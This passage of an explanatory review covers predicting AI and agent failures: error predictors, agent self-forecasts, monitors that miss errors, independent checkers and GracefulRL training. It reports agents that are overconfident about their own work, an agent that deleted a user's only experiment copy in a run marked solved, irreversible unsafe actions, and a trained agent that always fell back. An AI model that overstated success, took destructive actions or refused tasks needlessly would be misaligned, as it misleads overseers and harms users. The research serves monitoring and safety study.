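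The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, reports about 88 per cent accuracy at predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure is hard to compare with the preprint's, which are mostly AUROCs. On new tasks, those were 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama. GPT-4o got 71 per cent of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71 per cent accurate on them. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions for testing models cheaply.

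This assessor uses familiarity, since atypicality is a kind of unfamiliarity score. But atypicality is one of 19 inputs, and the random forest learns from each model's results how much weight to give it.

### Does an error predictor need its own familiarity check?

All these predictors are trained on examples, so unfamiliar inputs can make them fail too, possibly just when the main model becomes less reliable. This is the main objection to replacing unfamiliarity scores with error predictors. If it is right, engineers will still need to check whether an input is familiar to the predictor. The table shows results from the three studies as AUROCs, except for the last two rows, which give macro-F1. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either metric.

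| Predictor and model | Trained on | Tested on | Score on familiar / new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Trivia | Cities | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Trivia | GSM8K | 0.83 / 0.50 |
| Word embeddings, GPT-4o | Other benchmarks | New benchmarks | 0.85 / 0.40 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o | Other benchmarks | New benchmarks | 0.88 / 0.83 |
| Self-assessment, Qwen3-4B | Maths | Science | 0.80 / 0.51 |
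| Self-assessment, Qwen3-4B | Science | Maths | 0.64 / 0.78 |

The objection is partly right. Three of the six predictors did as badly as guessing, or worse, on the new data. The other three still worked, and Qwen3-4B assessed itself on maths almost as well after training on science questions as after training on maths. Self-assessment also transferred to coding, where training on maths raised Qwen3-1.7B's macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.64.

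A familiarity check would help only if it could separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, and the probe results suggest that resemblance is a poor predictor here too. For all six models, the trivia probe predicted errors better on simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", than on medal questions, such as who won gold in gymnastics in 1948, even though the medal questions look much more like trivia. A check for resemblance to trivia would probably have rejected the sums and accepted the medal questions. Rejecting GSM8K would have been correct, but none of these studies tested such a check.

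Zhou and colleagues think their assessor loses accuracy on new benchmarks mainly because its training questions cover too few combinations of demands. If so, engineers could use the demand ratings for a more relevant check, comparing a new question's demands with those of the training questions. This check would flag an unusually hard question on a common subject, but not a question with ordinary demands on an obscure subject. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the check would work only if GPT-4o rated new kinds of question accurately.

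A predictor with a high AUROC can still fail as a monitor, because AUROC doesn't test the threshold an operator would use. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a threshold set on trivia to sort the same questions into likely successes and failures, accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. The scores had shifted as a group, so the old threshold no longer separated successes from failures.

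Retraining on a modest number of labels from the new setting can often solve this. Retraining the probe and threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 77 per cent for Ministral on questions about cities, and from 52 to 94 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums. The probe performed well on trivia with as few as 160 training examples, so the labelling may not take much work. On GSM8K, however, retraining raised accuracy only to between 65 and 67 per cent, so more labels of the same kind might not be enough.

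Updating or replacing the main model can also make a predictor wrong. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's self-assessment to choose which problems the weaker Qwen3-1.7B should attempt. The share of problems chosen was 11 percentage points higher than the share Qwen3-1.7B could solve. With Qwen3-1.7B's own self-assessment, the excess was 0.3 points. The questions were the same in both cases, so no check on the inputs could have detected the mismatch.

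## Agents and robots that act over many steps

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and sees the result before choosing the next. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so an early mistake can ruin every later step. A monitor that checks one step at a time may find nothing unusual, because a command can look sensible even when it is part of a bad plan.

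### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a task takes 50 steps, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Treating this as the chance of success assumes that the steps are independent and that every mistake is fatal, and neither assumption holds for real agents.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, using human labels of where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0 per cent of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Some of this difference may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to be wrong, but the steps are clearly not independent.

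If an agent still gets 99 per cent of its steps right on average, but its mistakes cluster as they did in software engineering, the chance of 50 right steps in a row is about 74 per cent. More runs are free of mistakes, and the remaining runs contain more mistakes each.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. The software agents solved the task in 72 per cent of the runs in which they made a mistake, and the computer-use agents in 19 per cent. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, these recovery rates would raise the chance of success from 61 per cent to 89 per cent for the software agents and 68 per cent for the computer-use agents.

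Failed runs often look normal at the end. In software engineering and computer use, 84.1 per cent of them finished on a step labelled correct. About 43 per cent of failed runs had no single turning point.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. This is more useful than the probability that the current step is right, because many tasks have several valid routes. The paper also warns that pooling scores from all steps mixes the ability to predict failure with the effects of task difficulty and how far into the task each step comes. For example, if failed runs tend to be longer, a score that only counted steps would predict failure better than chance.

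### What agents predict about their own work

In the first of three tests in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks without first attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance.

Each model then received 512 sequences of nine paid contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if its code worked and losing a dollar if it failed. Half the tasks were within its ability, so a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and made a growing profit, although it got no better at ranking the tasks. All the models' choices were roughly rational given their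 own forecasts, so overconfidence was what cost them money.

The contracts came from tasks that either all the models in the original group had solved or all had failed. The test therefore measures how well a model judges general difficulty more than whether it knows its own strengths.

The third test used 500 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but one failed to run. Ten models gave a new forecast after every tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. All ten were overconfident. Only four could tell success from failure significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models improved early and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly but steadily on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

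In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model try to fix 100 harder software problems and another copy estimate the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for predicting success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast afterwards | Before | After | After, told to look for bugs |
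|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code didn't make the forecasts more accurate and may have made them worse, though the differences are within the margin of error for 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case where the code failed, the forecast chance of success had risen from 45 per cent before the attempt to 82 per cent after it.

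Forecasts made during the run were not much use either. Confidence fell in 97 per cent of Claude's runs, but it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), three open models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two much smaller models overestimated by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

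There is less evidence on the newest frontier agents, and some of it points to the opposite mistake of abstaining needlessly, as GPT-6 Astra did in the satellite-image tests.

An agent's internal activations may predict its success better than its output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several predictors on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. For two small coding models, a predictor called ARP, which reads internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the models' token probabilities. Training a model to assess itself, which worked for single problems, might also help with longer tasks.

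### Checking progress halfway

An operator would save the most money by stopping a doomed run early. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores make this possible. Five open models answered research questions, mostly by searching the web, and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the tested scores averaged more than 0.60.

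The perplexity of the agent's output, the closest of these scores to an unfamiliarity score, was unreliable even at the last step. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the model and the questions.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On the hardest set of web searches, 87 per cent of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. The confidence an agent states halfway through often refers to a line of search it is about to abandon. On command-line tasks, where changes to files persist and agents switch direction less often, stated confidence was a better predictor at the halfway point, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

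If an operator stopped every research run whose confidence was below 80 per cent at the halfway point, about 68 per cent of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62 per cent of all runs. At the end of a run, 95 per cent of those below the same threshold have failed, but they account for only 46 per cent of all failures. Restarting after a low final confidence score also gave better answers than pausing to rethink partway through, for a similar number of steps. Restarting suits research because searching changes nothing, but restarting can't undo a deleted file or a sent email.

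The final scores are much better here than in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. One possible reason is that a research agent can check its answer against every clue in the question, whereas the code reviewers had to predict the results of tests they couldn't see.

### A robot model that hardly responds to steering

A robot can plan with a learned dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after each possible command. A monitor can then compare each prediction with the training data and block any command whose predicted result is unfamiliar. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail when the model's predictions change too little from one command to another.

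A model was trained on driving without collisions. Near an obstacle, the data contained many positions but little variety in steering, because only some commands avoid a crash there. The model therefore learned little about what other commands would do, and predicted nearly the same result for all of them. Its prediction for a dangerous command looked like safe driving, so the monitor accepted the command.

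Let d be the distance between a new command and one in the training data. Suppose the true result changes by at least m·d, but the prediction changes by at most L·d, where L is smaller than m. Let ε₀ be the prediction error for the original command and γ the amount by which its unfamiliarity score falls below the alarm threshold. The score rises by at most K for each unit that the prediction moves. The error then exceeds a chosen level E without an alarm whenever

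(E + ε₀) / (m − L) < d ≤ γ / (K·L),

provided that d is small enough for these limits to hold.

For example, let m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2. For a command 1.5 units away, the prediction is wrong by at least 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.3. The score rises by at most 0.15, so there is no alarm. Calibrating the threshold doesn't solve this, because it limits false alarms on familiar inputs, not missed errors.

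Using several models doesn't necessarily help either. If they all respond too weakly, they agree with each other. In some cases, their disagreement fell as the command moved further from the data.

Yu and colleagues added a training penalty for responding too little to commands and applied it only where the data were dense. They then gave the robot random commands and let the monitor replace those it rejected. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended safely without and with the penalty.

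| Unfamiliarity score | Simulation, without / with | Real robot, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 60 / 80 | 24 / 38 |
| Flow matching (a density model) | 91 / 96 | 90 / 100 |
| Disagreement among models | 38 / 44 | 15 / 75 |

Every score improved, although the real-robot figures come from only 50 trials per method. The penalty makes the model respond more strongly to commands but doesn't ensure that the response is correct. It also isn't designed for other kinds of shift, such as changes in what the cameras see.

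### Running a simulator backwards

*Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) estimates a simulator's error directly. The simulator predicts the state of a physical system step by step, using each prediction as the next input, so errors build up. Scheinker trained one model to run both forwards and backwards in time. To check a prediction, the model runs forwards from a known state for some number of steps, then backwards for the same number. The error signal is the difference between the starting state and the state the model returns to, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the true future.

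Scheinker tested this on 50 simulations of magnetised plasma that the model had not seen. Deferring the 20 per cent of predictions with the highest estimated error reduced the average error of the rest by 15 per cent. Deferring the predictions furthest into the future reduced it by only 5 per cent. This comparison matters because errors grow as the model predicts further into the future, so any number that grows in the same way would seem to predict them.

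On familiar plasma, the spread among five sampled predictions was a slightly better guide to error than the round-trip signal. But five steps into an unfamiliar vortex simulation, the spread was smaller than on any of the 50 familiar simulations, so it ranked the vortex as the safest case. The round-trip signal ranked it as the riskiest at both five and ten steps. The test covered only one vortex, and the round-trip signal weakened later in the run.

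The check roughly doubles the computing needed for each prediction. It can also miss errors that cancel when the backward model retraces the steps. If that model shrinks the difference between two states by 10 per cent per step, only 12 per cent of an error remains after 20 steps. Like the robot model, it gives similar outputs for inputs that should lead to different ones. The benefit also depends on the system. For a turbulent layer of mixing gas, the signal's correlation with error at a fixed depth was only 0.11, and depth alone predicted errors about as well.

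### Tests and independent checkers

A software agent can often test the result of its work, though it usually can't run the work backwards. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents failed to notice 76 per cent of their first mistakes through reasoning alone. They still recovered from most of them because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback to help them find a fix.

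Tests usually take few resources to run, but someone has to write them, and they catch only the problems they check for. Suvarna and colleagues found that checking the wrong properties was among the most common problems in failed runs. Tests of the final result can also miss harm done along the way. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75 per cent of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the whole record.

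Another model can check a run for mistakes, but not yet reliably. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best accuracy was 26.8 per cent in software engineering and 32.3 per cent in computer use. The test is strict because the model has to name the exact step. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones.

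A small checker called Scout, trained on about 1,900 labelled runs, found mistakes more accurately than these much larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on command-line tasks and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on software tasks. On scientific tasks, which were not in its training data, success rose from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent. This approach requires human labels for training and several complete attempts at each task.

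When an agent attempts a task many times, a checker may not recognise the successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times. On the easier benchmark, picking an attempt at random gave a success rate of 42.0 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent when Qwen chose and 64.6 per cent when GLM-5.2 chose. A perfect checker would have reached only 85.0 per cent, because all 32 attempts failed on the remaining tasks. The models judged only written logs, so a checker that ran its own tests might do better.

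Telling a reviewer to look for bugs also helps somewhat. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, this instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for good and bad code about equally. Rescaling the original forecasts would have calibrated them better.

### Agreement between attempts

Another option is to run the whole task several times and compare the answers. Li and colleagues did this for two of their models, with eight attempts per question. On web research, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the confidence stated at the end of a single run. On a set of expert-level questions, semantic entropy did better than stated confidence, at 0.78 to 0.82 compared with 0.74 to 0.76.

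Running eight attempts takes about eight times as much computation as running one, and they can't be compared until they finish. Comparing them also misses any error that every attempt repeats. Using different models doesn't always solve this. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict success or failure before the software tasks began. All three made the same prediction for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

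### Training models to fail safely

Developers can also train an agent to stop or choose a safe alternative when it is unlikely to succeed. The obvious method is to give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and some value c in between for a safe fallback. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that this often goes wrong. In a maze task with c = 0.4, the agent soon learned to take the fallback every time.

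Once an agent almost always falls back, it rarely succeeds, so training gives it little reason to change. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm gives a small chance of success much more weight. For example, a simple agent might choose directly between three outcomes and currently succeed 1 per cent of the time, fall back 98 per cent and err 1 per cent. With c = 0.4, the logarithm pushes this agent towards success about 100 times more strongly than the ordinary reward does.

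The GracefulRL objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, can't tell which attempts will work, and c is 0.8. It should always fall back under the ordinary reward, but under the GracefulRL objective it does best by attempting the problem a quarter of the time.

On AIME problems, a small Qwen model trained this way had an error rate of 79.1 per cent when told always to attempt an answer and 8.9 per cent when told to avoid guessing. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower when told to avoid guessing, although it declined at least 73 per cent of the problems.

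The method also worked over several steps in Minesweeper, where the agent uncovers squares and loses if it hits a mine. The fallback was to survive without finishing the board. With c = 0.5, errors fell from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent and success rose from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent, compared with a model trained only to win. That model made many more errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only remaining chance of a reward.

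This training adds no separate checker when the agent is in use, but it requires many practice attempts and a reliable way to label their outcomes. If the labels miss a harm, such as the deleted experiment, the attempt would still count as a success. Developers also have to define a safe fallback for each kind of task. Arora and colleagues didn't test the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where stopping halfway could leave a system broken.
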